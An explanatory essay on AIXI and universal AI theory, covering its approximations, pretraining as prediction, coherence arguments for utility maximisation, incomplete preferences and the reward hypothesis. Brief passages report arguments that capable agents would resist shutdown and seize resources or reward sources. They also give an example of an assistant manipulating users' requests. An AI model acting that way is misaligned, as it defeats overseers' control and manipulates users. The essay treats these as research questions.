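This way of choosing is called evidential decision theory, and it is controversial. Causal decision theorists reply that the agent's choice doesn't affect its copy's, and that betraying leaves the agent better off whatever the copy does. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents eventually behave almost optimally according to their own beliefs, including beliefs about how similar the other agents are. The theorem describes how evidential reasoners eventually behave, but it doesn't settle whether one should reason that way.

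An agent that predicts its own actions can also be too cautious. In an example from Wyeth, an agent on an island wants to reach another island and can swim well, but could also let itself drown. Suppose staying is worth 0.5, arriving is worth 1 and drowning is worth 0. AIXI plans to jump in and swim, so it values jumping at 1. An agent that only predicts its later actions, and gives itself a 40% chance of swimming once it is in the water, values jumping at 0.4. It therefore stays and never finds out that it would have swum. The same lack of self-trust would let it learn to avoid the radioactive rooms. Wyeth tried to prove that an agent with enough self-trust acts almost optimally, but has since marked the proof as broken.

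### Is the view from outside a harmless idealisation?

For many purposes it is. A chess program doesn't need a hypothesis about someone unplugging its computer, and the vacuum robot's designer can put a sturdy case around its circuits. Even where the barrier is imperfect, a small change to AIXI may be enough. Wyeth and Hutter designed a version that recalculates what it would have done at every past step, so it can treat any difference from what it actually did as an effect of the environment. That should let the cleaning robot learn how radiation affects it.

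Some of the critics' examples are also weaker than they seem. In Soares's Heating Up game, an agent can take one prize from a box or do a long calculation that unlocks all ten, but the box destroys the prizes if the agent's computer gets too hot. Soares argues that no environment in Hutter's framework captures this, because the heat comes from the agent's computation and not from its actions. Wyeth replies that a practical approximation of AIXI that controls which computations it runs will learn that some of them produce heat. This is a good reply, but it treats computations as actions, which moves the barrier between agent and environment.

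*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) treats an embedded agent as a finite region of a larger computational world, such as a patch of cells in the Game of Life. It proves that if the agent's inputs are exactly the surrounding cells that can affect it, the agent is equivalent to an ordinary one that acts on a partly observable environment. For a square of 10 by 10 cells, the next state depends only on the square itself and the 44 cells around it, so the condition holds if all 44 count as inputs. If only the ten along one side count, a glider that hits another side can change the agent without appearing in its inputs.

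This result supports the defence on the question of describing agents. The usual diagram can be drawn around an embedded agent if radiation, heat and an engineer's edits all count as percepts. The result gives less support to AIXI as a standard for what such an agent should do, because a finite region can carry out only some policies and the world is always bigger than the agent. Lewandowski and colleagues therefore study a different goal, which they call interactivity. An agent scores well if its future behaviour is complex but predictable from its past, and they prove that an agent that ever stops learning falls short of the best score. In their experiments, standard deep networks failed to sustain interactivity, while deep networks without the usual nonlinear steps succeeded, and larger ones did better.

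The idealisation is least reliable for an agent that can change its own program or that deals with copies of itself. Reflective oracles do the most to help with copies, but the agent still has unlimited computing power, so they don't help a designer whose machine has to fit inside the world it models. Wyeth, who still works on AIXI, no longer expects its theory to address that problem directly and thinks studying approximations of AIXI may be more useful.

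## Has the theory of AIXI helped anyone build AI?

No computer can search every possible chess game to its end, but programmers still design chess programs to approximate that search. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) proposes using AIXI in a similar way, as a gold standard for practical programs to aim at. Engineers have used the theory directly in only a few small systems. Researchers have used it more to explain why systems built without it work. It has also shaped the careers of several people at Google DeepMind, a leading AI company.

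### How far out of reach is it?

Leike and Hutter proved that a program's guesses can eventually settle on the choices of a nearly optimal agent, but not always on those of AIXI. They think an ideal that no program can approach in this way would be useless as a guide to practical research.

One reason AIXI can't be computed is that actions can tie. Suppose two levers have exactly the same value. AIXI may pull either, but a program that calculates the values ever more precisely can't determine whether they are equal or differ in some digit it hasn't reached yet, so its provisional choice might keep changing forever. This problem goes away if the program may choose any action whose value is within a small margin of the best, because it can then settle on either lever.

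The remaining difficulty comes from learning rather than planning. If the environment is computable and known, a program can compute a nearly optimal policy outright. Under the universal prior, a program can only keep improving its approximations, with no way to determine how good they are. Some of the programs it has to consider run forever without printing anything, and no general method can distinguish these from programs that are merely slow.

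Hutter's computable version, AIXI*tl*, considers only programs shorter than *l* bits and runs each for less than time *t* per cycle. According to *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009), the agent then picks the output with the highest provable lower bound on its value. Without the proof, the agent could pick a program's output because the program overestimates its reward.

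The number of programs makes this impractical. There are about 10³⁰ programs of up to 100 bits, the length of a dozen characters of text. A machine that ran a billion billion of them every second would need about 40,000 years for one decision. This slowdown doesn't grow over the agent's life, so a theorist can treat it as a constant factor and ignore it. Asymptotic bounded optimality had the same weakness, because it set no limit on how much faster the machine could be.

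### AIXI on a workstation

Veness and colleagues built the first practical approximation of AIXI by replacing each half of Hutter's equation, prediction and planning, with an algorithm that an ordinary computer could run. The journal version of their paper appeared in 2011.

For prediction, "A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation" replaced the set of all programs with a set of small trees. Each tree uses the last few bits of the history to predict the next bit. One tree might use only the last bit, while another also uses the bit before it if the last one was 0. The agent learns the probabilities by counting. If 1 has followed a certain context three times and 0 once, the agent gives 1 a probability of (3 + ½) / (4 + 1) = 0.7 the next time that context occurs.

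Simpler trees get more weight, as short programs do under the universal prior. If the agent looks back at most three bits, the two trees just described have weights of 1/8 and 1/32. An algorithm called context-tree weighting computes the exact weighted average of all the trees' predictions without going through them one by one. In most of the tasks the agent looked back up to 96 bits, which allows far more trees than any computer could list, but predicting each bit took only about 96 steps.

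Exact planning was also impossible. In one task, a mouse in a maze has 4 possible moves and 16 possible observations, so looking eight moves ahead means considering at least 64⁸ futures, or about 281 trillion. The agent used Monte Carlo tree search instead, which samples some of the possible futures and stores them as a branching tree. For near-optimal play it needed between 250 and 25,000 samples per decision, depending on the task. Each sample has four stages:

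1. Starting from the present, the agent moves down the tree. It favours actions that have done well in earlier samples or that it has rarely tried, and draws each percept from its predictor.
2. When it reaches the edge of the tree, it adds a new branch.
3. It then chooses actions at random until it has looked as far ahead as it is allowed to.
4. It adds up the rewards and updates the average for every branch on the path.

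When time runs out, the agent takes the action with the highest average. In theory it needs no extra exploration, but it looked only 2 to 12 steps ahead, which is often too few for it to benefit from what it learns. The researchers therefore made it act at random for much of its training.

They tested it on nine tasks. The table gives the experience and search time it needed for near-optimal play on eight of them, and its average reward per cycle.

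| Task | Cycles of experience | Search time per decision | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor of four cells | 5,000 | 0.1 s | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 0.5 s | 1.28 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 10.6 s | 1.12 |
| Extended tiger | 50,000 | 12.6 s | 3.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 0.3 s | 0.24 |
| Noughts and crosses | 500,000 | 4.1 s | 0.60 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 2.5 s | 0.25 |
| Poker with three cards | 5,000,000 | 0.1 s | 0.06 |

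In the tiger task, a tiger is behind one of two doors and gold is behind the other. The agent gets a reward of 10 for finding the gold, −100 for meeting the tiger and −1 each time it listens for the tiger. Listening gives the right answer 85% of the time. After listening once, opening the door that seems safe has an expected reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. After two answers that agree, the expected reward is about 6.7. A good agent therefore has to learn to listen more than once.

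The ninth task was a version of Pacman in which the agent sees only the walls next to it and whatever is in its line of sight. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill.

One program learned all of these games without being told the rules, and it matched or beat two rival general-purpose learners in every game where the researchers compared them. This was an achievement, although the researchers adjusted settings such as search depth for each task. They also wrote that it would be unrealistic to expect the program to cope with real images or sound, because these are hard to predict from short patterns of recent bits.

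This is the clearest case of someone using AIXI to build a system. Even here, both main algorithms already existed. The theory showed how to combine them and gave a reason to expect the combination to work. Later work has mostly stayed on a similar scale. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, a 2017 survey by Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, observed that theorists had proved many optimality results about agents of this kind, but that experimental work had progressed less.

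### Letting the predictor do the planning

Veness and colleagues also tried a much cruder planner that built no tree. It did about as well on most tasks and failed badly only on the extended tiger task, where the agent has to sit down to listen and stand up to open a door. They attributed the cruder planner's success to the simplicity of their tasks, in which an accurate model mattered more than planning many steps ahead. Later theorists asked whether a good enough predictor could make planning unnecessary.

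In *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues pointed out that pure planning is wasteful because the agent has to start again after every percept. Successful programs such as MuZero save some of this effort by training a network to predict the moves their own search will choose. Self-AIXI, the agent Catt and colleagues designed, goes further. It has a mixture of policies as well as a mixture of environments, and it uses the policies to predict its own later actions. It then takes the action that leads to the most reward if it goes on to behave as predicted.

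The two-lever machine with ten pulls shows the difference. AIXI starts with the right lever because it plans to make good use of what it learns. If Self-AIXI expects to pull levers at random after the first pull, it values starting with the right lever at 3.35 and the left at 3.65, so it pulls the left. If it expects to use what it learns, it values the right at 5.6 and the left at 5.5, so it pulls the right. Its choices therefore improve as it comes to expect better choices from itself.

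Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI eventually does as well as AIXI, provided that its shortfall after actions it doesn't take is not much larger than after actions it does take. They conjectured that this condition holds. The version by Kim and Lee that keeps acting at random doesn't need the condition. Both versions must include their own policy among those they consider, and Wyeth and colleagues use reflective oracles to arrange this. They also suggest that Self-AIXI describes human planning, since people plan without knowing which strategy they will end up following.

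In February 2026, Kim and Lee removed the model of the environment as well. Most practical reinforcement learning already does without one, but nobody had proved that such an agent could be optimal in general environments. Their agent, AIQI (Universal AI with Q-Induction), predicts only how much reward will follow each action. Its estimate for action *a* after history *h* is

Q(*h*, *a*) = Σ *z* × ψ(*z* | *h*, *a*).

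Here *z* is the total reward over the next *H* steps, rounded to one of a fixed number of levels, with later rewards counting for less. ψ is a Bayesian mixture of ways to predict that total. AIQI takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally acts at random.

AIQI has to learn from totals that arrive late. If *H* is 4, at step 13 the totals that began at steps 10, 11 and 12 are still incomplete. AIQI therefore uses four predictors that take turns. The one responsible for step 13 learns from the totals that began at steps 1, 5 and 9, which are all complete.

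Kim and Lee proved that, for any margin, a suitable AIQI will eventually stay within that margin of the best policy in every environment in its class, as long as its predictors contain a grain of truth. AIXI cannot do this because it doesn't randomise.

But AIQI can't always learn from someone else's experience. Suppose a machine gives a reward of 1 for pressing red four times in a row, 0 for starting with red and then making a mistake, and 0.3 for starting with any other button. AIQI watches a clumsy teacher who completes the sequence in only 15% of the attempts that start with red. It learns that starting with red yields 0.15 on average, so it chooses another button. AIXI would work out the rule and press red four times. This is a significant weakness because learning from a teacher was one of the better answers to the complaint that AIXI doesn't explore enough.

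Both newer agents have done well in small tests. An approximation of Self-AIXI beat an approximation of AIXI in three environments and matched it in two. A version of AIQI earned more reward than the agent of Veness and colleagues when both had limited computing time, though the older agent can play optimally with far more time. The tests of AIQI used rock-paper-scissors, three-card poker and the 4 × 4 grid, all from the 2009 paper, so after 17 years direct applications of the theory had not moved far beyond its first examples.

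### Does pretraining approximate universal prediction?

The theory may be more useful for explaining systems that engineers built without it. A language model first learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text, a stage called pretraining. It is not obvious why this produces a system that can learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt.

Suppose a network trains on sequences of coin tosses, half from fair coins and half from coins that always land heads. Among the sequences that start with three heads, 17 out of 18 continue with a fourth. Training penalises the network by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each toss, so after three heads it does best by predicting a fourth with probability 17/18. Someone who knew about the two kinds of coin would get the same number from Bayes's rule. The network therefore ends up acting as if it were working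 out which kind of coin it faces, although nobody told it that there were two kinds.

If random computer programs replace the coins, the ideal network becomes Solomonoff's predictor. In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues generated random programs in a language with seven instructions, ran each for up to 1,000 steps, and trained networks to predict the output, which was at most 256 symbols long. They compared five kinds of network, each in three sizes. They also trained networks on sequences from random context trees and on 15 tasks such as arithmetic and reversing a string.

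On the context trees, the largest transformer (the kind of network behind today's language models) matched context-tree weighting, the best possible predictor for that data. Larger networks also did better on the output of random programs. Exact Solomonoff prediction was not available for comparison, but every network's loss was below a rough upper limit on the loss of Solomonoff prediction. Transformers trained on random programs also did slightly better on the 15 tasks, which suggests that they had learned some generally useful patterns. However, they failed on sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times as long as those in training.

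The first result, that a transformer can learn to act like a Bayesian mixture over a large set of simple models, is the strongest because it compares a network with a known optimum. The evidence about universal prediction is much weaker. Grau-Moya and colleagues write that they can't guarantee that their networks share the universality of Solomonoff's predictor. They also say one could argue that language models roughly approximate that predictor, since they can learn from examples in a prompt.

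Real training is never perfect, and Li and Teng (2026) worked out how much this can matter in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*. Suppose a predictor copies the ideal one except after an opening that occurs in one sequence in a million, when it guesses at random for 10,000 symbols. This raises its average loss by at most 0.01 bits per sequence, which has little effect on training. But in an environment that always starts with this opening, the predictor's squared errors add up to about 5,000, while the ideal predictor's total would be at most about 14.

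The extra error is small on average when each environment is as common as it was in training. Li and Teng think this helps explain why language models can do well on benchmarks but badly on rare tasks. They also use it to justify producing extra training data for rare but important tasks. Their theorems show what can go wrong, but don't show that it does in actual models.

This is a good explanation of why prediction can teach a network to learn, but it relies more on Bayesian inference than on AIXI, because the coin argument works for any mixture of sources. Language models train on what people have written, not on the output of random programs, and Grau-Moya and colleagues count this as an advantage because human text suits the tasks people care about. The universal prior describes a limit that more varied data might approach, but we can explain what pretraining on human text does without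 it.

### AIXI as the top of a scale

In a Google DeepMind report, Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, place AI systems on a single scale of intelligence. Human-level AI matches the median person on most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence would outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who had ten years to work on one problem with the technology of 2010. AIXI is at the top, because by definition no agent has a higher Legg-Hutter intelligence.

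They add that because AIXI is a method of learning, a trained language model can be fairly compared only with an AIXI that has already seen the model's training data. Even then, a transformer might do better on a particular set of tests, and AIXI is certain to do better only when the range of tasks is broad enough.

The report combines these two lines of work. If a predictor can do most of AIXI's planning, and pretraining produces increasingly general predictors, then developers might make a lot of progress by pretraining a large model and adding search and planning. Genewein and colleagues see this as some support for the view that current methods could lead to superintelligence, but they call the arguments incomplete and inconclusive.

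They acknowledge that today's models still have trouble with continual learning, very long contexts and robust planning. They also acknowledge that average performance over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for systems that have to be useful in this one, and that the choice of reference machine may matter in practice. They compare the theory to thermodynamics, which doesn't explain how to build a modern engine, and concede that "arguably modern AI developments are not mainly driven by Universal AI theory". This concession carries weight because the theory's inventor is one of them.

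AIXI matters less to the report's argument than its place at the top of the scale suggests. It supports the claim that intelligence has a definable upper limit, but it doesn't show how far above people that limit is, or how much computing power each step towards it would require. The report says it doesn't use the Legg-Hutter score literally. Its reasons for expecting machines to pass human level are mostly practical. For example, engineers can copy a program along with everything it has learned, and run it faster on better hardware.

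### From the theory to DeepMind

The theory's influence on people is easier to document. Legg wrote a doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence under Hutter's supervision and co-founded DeepMind in 2010. Catt wrote a thesis on AIXI under Hutter and Joel Veness, the 2009 paper's lead author, and all three later worked at Google DeepMind. The 2024 paper on universal prediction experiments has eleven authors, all of whom gave Google DeepMind as their affiliation. They include Hutter and Laurent Orseau, who proved some of the main results about AIXI's limits.

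These careers show that a leading company hired people who had worked on the theory and funded more of that work. Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence as success in a wide range of environments may also have encouraged DeepMind to build agents that could learn many different games. Author lists can't establish this, though, and other researchers had similar ambitions without AIXI.

Some of the influence also went from Go programs to AIXI research. David Silver, who also co-wrote the 2009 paper, later led the work on AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which also used Monte Carlo tree search. But Go programs were already using this kind of search successfully before Veness and colleagues adapted it for their approximation of AIXI.

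## Must a rational agent maximise a single utility function?

Russell and Norvig's agent maximises expected utility, and AIXI maximises expected reward. Both assume that everything an agent cares about fits on a single scale. The main support for this assumption is von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem of 1944. Some AI researchers also argue that an agent without such a scale would waste resources, so any sufficiently capable machine will end up with one. The theorem is sound, but their argument has a gap.

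### What the theorem proves

The theorem concerns preferences between lotteries. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and a guaranteed outcome counts as a lottery with one entry. The theorem assumes four axioms.

| Axiom | What it requires | A preference that violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. | Someone cannot compare an apple with an orange at all. |
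| Transitivity | If X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z. | Someone can't taste one extra lump of sugar, so is indifferent between one lump and two and between two and three, but prefers three to one. |
| Independence | Mixing X and Y with the same chance of a third lottery does not change which is better. | Someone prefers an apple to a banana, but prefers a coin toss for a banana or chocolate to a coin toss for an apple or chocolate. |
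| Continuity | If X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and another is worse. | Someone would like a second candy bar, but would not accept any risk of death for it, however small. |

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if they rank lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. This function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

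A small example shows how the proof works. Suppose an agent prefers an apple to a banana and a banana to chocolate. We can give the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst 0, as on Ramsey's scale. The banana then has a utility of 0.6 if the agent is indifferent between it and a gamble with a 0.6 chance of the apple and a 0.4 chance of chocolate. Now consider a coin toss for an apple or a banana. Independence allows us to replace the banana with that gamble, so the toss is worth as much as a 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 chance of an apple, with chocolate otherwise. Every lottery reduces to a chance of the best outcome and otherwise the worst, and the agent prefers the lottery with the higher chance of the best. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) gives a version of the proof in the proof-checking language Lean 4.

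The theorem doesn't show that any person or machine satisfies the axioms. It doesn't require the agent to calculate utilities, and it doesn't restrict what the agent wants. It also doesn't show that violating the axioms harms an agent, which takes a separate argument.

### Paying to end up where you started

The usual argument describes a money pump. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) retells the original example from 1955, in which a university offers an academic a full professorship at $5,000. The academic prefers this to an associate professorship at $5,500 because it is more prestigious and pays only slightly less. For the same reason, they prefer the associate professorship to an assistant professorship at $6,000. But they prefer the assistant professorship to the full one because it pays a lot more.

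The dean knows this, and charges the academic $20 to exchange the full professorship for the assistant one. The academic then pays $20 to move up to associate professor, and another $20 to become a full professor again. The academic is back to the original contract but $60 poorer, and the dean can repeat the trades.

An academic who knew that the dean would make only these three offers could avoid this loss. They would accept the third offer, so accepting the second would lead back to the full professorship at a total loss of $60. They would rather remain an assistant professor, so they refuse the second offer. They have then made an ordinary purchase, paying $20 for a contract they prefer to the original.

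Gustafsson repairs the argument by changing the offers:

1. The dean asks for $20 to call off the negotiations and leave the academic with the full professorship.
2. If the academic refuses, the dean offers to exchange the full professorship for the associate one.
3. If the academic refuses again, the dean offers to exchange it for the assistant one.

The academic would accept the third offer. The second offer is therefore a choice between the associate and assistant professorships, and they would take the associate one. The first is a choice between the associate professorship and the full professorship minus $20, so they pay the $20. They could have kept the full professorship for nothing by refusing every offer. Because foresight leads them to pay here, this is a strong argument against circular preferences.

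### From money pumps to machines

In 2007 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that an agent can avoid such vulnerabilities only if it maximises expected utility. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, later made a similar case, citing a "great big family of discovered theorems". The argument is that an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will sometimes follow a dominated strategy, meaning one that is worse than some alternative in a way the agent cares about and better in none. According to the argument, sufficiently advanced machines won't do this, so they will act as utility maximisers. Its proponents often add that such machines would probably gather resources and resist attempts to switch them off.

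*There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) examines the theorems that people cite and finds that none supports the first step. Neither the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem nor Savage's mentions dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments show that an agent can lose money for certain if its degrees of belief violate the laws of probability, but they don't restrict its preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest. It shows that a policy avoids domination only if it maximises expected utility for some probabilities, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

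A commenter on Thornley's essay replied that informal summaries of theorems always leave out some assumptions. The commenter also proved a small theorem of the kind Thornley had said did not exist: if an agent puts a price on every exchange and never loses money on a series of exchanges that ends where it began, its preferences are not circular. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that having non-circular preferences is a much weaker requirement than maximising expected utility. By the end they agreed on the mathematics and disagreed mainly about what to call it. Thornley is still right that the argument needs completeness, which Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three axioms also assume.

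### Agents with gaps in their preferences

Completeness is a substantive requirement, even though an agent that must choose will choose something. An agent can lack a preference in two ways, through indifference or through a preferential gap, and completeness rules out the second. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer either one as soon as it contains an extra dollar. In Thornley's other example, someone can have a Fabergé egg or their long-lost wedding album and prefers neither. If they still have no preference after a dollar is added to the egg, they have a preferential gap.

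A gap seems to allow a money pump. The owner of the egg exchanges it for the album, which they consider no worse, and then exchanges the album for the egg minus a dollar, which they also consider no worse. They have lost a dollar, though their preferences didn't force them to make either exchange. Thornley proposes a rule that prevents the loss, under which an agent never chooses an option worse than one it has already turned down. Having given up the egg, the owner will not accept the egg minus a dollar. If the agent has foresight and its strict preferences are transitive, the rule never makes it act against a preference.

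*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) turned a similar rule into a formal theory. The agent picks a currently acceptable plan that no other currently acceptable plan previously beat. Petersen proved that an agent that follows this rule and plans backwards from the end never chooses a sure loss, even under uncertainty. Some decision theorists had already given up completeness. *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (Bradley, 2015) states that rationality does not require it.

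Gustafsson objects to rules of this kind, arguing that only the options still open should matter. Once the owner has exchanged the egg for the album, the loss of the original egg is a sunk cost. If they have no preference between the album and the egg minus a dollar, then on this view the lost egg shouldn't make either choice irrational. Gustafsson constructs a money pump that works on agents who consider only the options still open. Suppose a dealer makes the egg's owner four offers in turn: pay $1 to end the trading, pay $2 to end it, exchange the egg for the album, or exchange it for the album minus $1.

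The owner again reasons backwards. At the fourth offer they might choose either way and could end up with the album minus $1, so at the third they take the whole album. At the second they might choose the album or the egg minus $2. To avoid losing $2, they pay $1 at the first offer, although they could have kept the egg for free by refusing every offer.

An owner who follows Thornley's rule avoids exploitation. After refusing to pay $1, they won't pay $2, and after refusing the album, they won't accept it minus a dollar. They keep the dollar that an owner who ignores past options loses, so a designer seems to have little reason to prefer an owner of the second kind, even if Gustafsson is right that it is odd to care about options that are no longer available. The argument about capable machines concerns what they will do, so a rule that a programmer can write down is enough to show that avoiding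 exploitation doesn't require complete preferences.

### Would such an agent fill its own gaps?

Wentworth and Lorell raise a different objection in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). Wentworth had earlier defended incomplete preferences, but he and Lorell now argue that an agent with gaps in its preferences can do better by its own standards if it commits itself to filling them.

Their example is a pizza that John and David share. Either can veto an exchange of toppings.

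| Topping | David's utility | John's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John refuses to exchange their mushroom pizza for anchovy, and David refuses to exchange anchovy for pepperoni. Suppose they sign a contract under which John sometimes allows the first exchange and David sometimes allows the second. If this lowers their chance of ending up with mushroom by 10 percentage points and raises their chance of pepperoni by the same amount, with the chance of anchovy unchanged, each gains 0.1 on average. The pair now act more like a single agent with complete preferences.

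The contract improves on the veto. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge some weak points, including that John and David look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. Petersen denies that agents with gaps in their preferences must follow dominated strategies, because whether they do depends on how they choose. A pair who planned ahead under Petersen's rule would not end up with mushroom when they could have had pepperoni.

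It is still unclear whether Petersen's agent keeps its gaps or fills them by choosing. Petersen compares it to a mule that can't compare hay with water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could equally well have set off towards the water. A commenter on Petersen's article objected that the agent still fills its gaps, only at the first step. The commenter has a point about a single run, because an observer who sees only that run could describe the mule as preferring hay. The difference between keeping the gaps and filling them shows up over many runs, or when someone adds a little to one side and the mule still has no preference.

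Whether capable agents can keep gaps in their preferences matters for safety because Thornley has proposed using such gaps to design machines that people can switch off. A machine with a gap between shutting down early and shutting down late would have no reason to give anything up to bring about either. The proposal would fail if capable agents always filled their gaps, but so far nobody has shown that they must. Complete preferences may still be more common in practice, since an agent that has them doesn't need to remember what it turned down.

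### How much does maximising utility predict?

Even if a machine has complete preferences and satisfies the other axioms, that may tell us very little about its behaviour, because a utility function can apply to whole histories. If the history in which the academic pays the dean $60 for nothing has a utility of 1, and every other history has a utility of 0, then the academic who pays is maximising utility perfectly. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that even a system that does nothing maximises some utility function.

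Gustafsson answers that only some differences between outcomes are rational to care about for their own sake, and that whether a dean has exploited you is not one of them. If utility depends only on the final contract and the money left, circular trading is a mistake again. To predict what a machine will do, one can similarly assume that its goals concern, say, resources or the state of the world at some later time. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that results of this kind exist. For example, with a wide range of utility functions that have no time limit, maximisers seek power over their environment. But such predictions depend on the assumption about goals, which needs its own evidence, such as measurements of what language models prefer.

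Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject expected utility as the standard of rationality for other reasons too. They agree with Thornley on completeness, and add that people often have values they can't trade off. Someone may have to choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. A machine with a complete ranking would push such a person towards one option before they had formed a preference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also cite a proof that, for a large class of utility functions, no efficient method can make choices that satisfy the axioms and maximise the function. Finally, they object that the theory provides no guidance on which preferences are worth having.

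The objection about computation is weaker than it looks, because bounded optimality already allows for limited machines and still compares their programs by expected utility. Defenders can answer the objection about guidance by saying that the theory is about choosing means and was never meant to supply ends. The argument from values that people can't compare is the strongest of these, because it shows that designers have a reason to leave gaps in an agent's preferences, and not just that such gaps are acceptable.

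Zhi-Xuan and colleagues illustrate this with assistants that work on many tasks. Suppose an assistant receives a reward of 1 for each easy request it fulfils and 0.5 for each hard one, and adds up its rewards across requests. It gains 0.5 each time it persuades a user to replace a hard request with an easy one. They suggest giving the assistant complete preferences about how to fulfil any series of requests, but none between one series and another. It would then work hard on whatever users asked for, without any reliable tendency to influence their requests. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues admit that nobody knows how to build such an assistant at scale.

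### Is reward enough?

Reinforcement learning researchers have a parallel dispute about reward. In 2004 Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders, proposed the "reward hypothesis", that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected total of a single number the agent receives. "Reward is enough" (2021), by David Silver and colleagues, went further and proposed that we can understand intelligence and its associated abilities as serving to maximise reward.

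*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) combines Sutton's version of the hypothesis, that every goal can be thought of as maximising reward, with John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If both are right, solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI.

Murphy observes that whether the hypothesis is true depends on what one means by goals and purposes. Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, including lotteries over histories. If the preferences satisfy the four axioms, a utility function exists, and one can define the reward at each step as the change in utility. But calculating that reward may require remembering everything that has happened. Practical systems normally use a reward that depends only on the latest observation and action, and for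 this Bowling and colleagues prove that a fifth axiom is necessary and sufficient. Together, the five axioms guarantee a utility function of the form

u(*t* followed by *h*) = r(*t*) + γ(*t*) × u(*h*),

where *t* is one step, *h* is the history after it, r is the reward and γ is a discount between 0 and 1. The new axiom requires that if the same step comes before two histories, the strength of the preference between them changes only by the factor γ(*t*). If two histories are worth 10 and 4, for example, and the step has a discount of 0.5, then they must differ by 3 after it instead of 6.

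Keeping a promise violates this axiom. Suppose returning a book matters only if the agent has promised to do so. Without the promise, returning the book and keeping the book have equal utility. After the promise, their utilities differ by, say, 1, and no discount can turn a difference of 0 into 1. The usual solution is to include a record of the promise in what the agent observes, so that the latest step contains the relevant facts. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that careful design can do this, but they stress that simple rewards don't do it by themselves.

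Better observations can't solve the problem of completeness. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes this problem the main objection, because a designer who uses reward can express only goals whose values are all comparable. Bowling and colleagues mention justice and mercy as virtues that may not be comparable. A designer could give the agent several separate rewards instead, but the agent would then need another rule for choosing when they conflict.

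These results show which goals Sutton's hypothesis covers, which settles it about as well as mathematics can. They do not establish the claim of Silver and colleagues, because a goal may be easy to express as reward and still be very hard to learn from reward. One example is opening a lock that gives no feedback until the agent tries the right code.

### AIXI with other goals

AIXI can also pursue goals other than reward. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, replace its total reward with a utility function on the whole history of actions and percepts. One motive is safety. An agent that maximises reward might seize control of the source of its reward, so a designer may want to specify a different goal.

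Some utility functions have no optimal policy. Suppose the agent can press a button once, and pressing it at step *t* gives a utility of 1 − 1/*t*. Pressing at step 10 gives 0.9 and pressing at step 100 gives 0.99, so pressing one step later is always better. But never pressing gives 0, so no policy is best. Wyeth and Hutter therefore require the utility function to be continuous, which means that events far enough in the future can change the utility only slightly. They prove that an optimal policy then exists.

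A harder problem is that, as with joint AIXI, the probabilities of the next percepts can add up to less than 1 because some programs stop printing. Researchers have usually interpreted the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter suggest that it could equally represent ignorance, because these programs have only stopped making predictions and anything might happen next. They value each policy by its worst continuation, using a tool from imprecise probability theory called the Choquet integral.

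The choice of interpretation can change what the agent does. In one of their examples, a safe action gives a reward of 1. A risky action gives 2, but half the time the interaction ends before the reward arrives. The weight of each step is half that of the one before, starting at 1/2. Always choosing the safe action is worth 1. If the end of the interaction means death, always choosing the risky action is worth

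2 × (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/4 + …) = 2/3,

so the agent plays safe. Now suppose the end means ignorance, and the only possible rewards are 1 and 2. The worst continuation then gives 1 at every step. The risky policy is worth 1 plus an extra 1/3 for the steps that the agent can still predict, so it beats the safe one. If 0 is also a possible reward, the worst continuation gives nothing and the value falls back to 2/3.

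Under the death interpretation, dying looks like an improvement when all rewards are negative. The worst-case interpretation avoids this problem, and for suitable utility functions a program can approximate the resulting values from below. But Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance doesn't by itself justify expecting the worst, and they describe their analysis as exploratory. Their more general AIXI also keeps the assumption that Thornley and others dispute. It still ranks all its policies on a single scale, because even the worst-case values are equivalent to expected utilities under a suitably extended utility function.

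## What goes wrong when the objective is fixed in advance?

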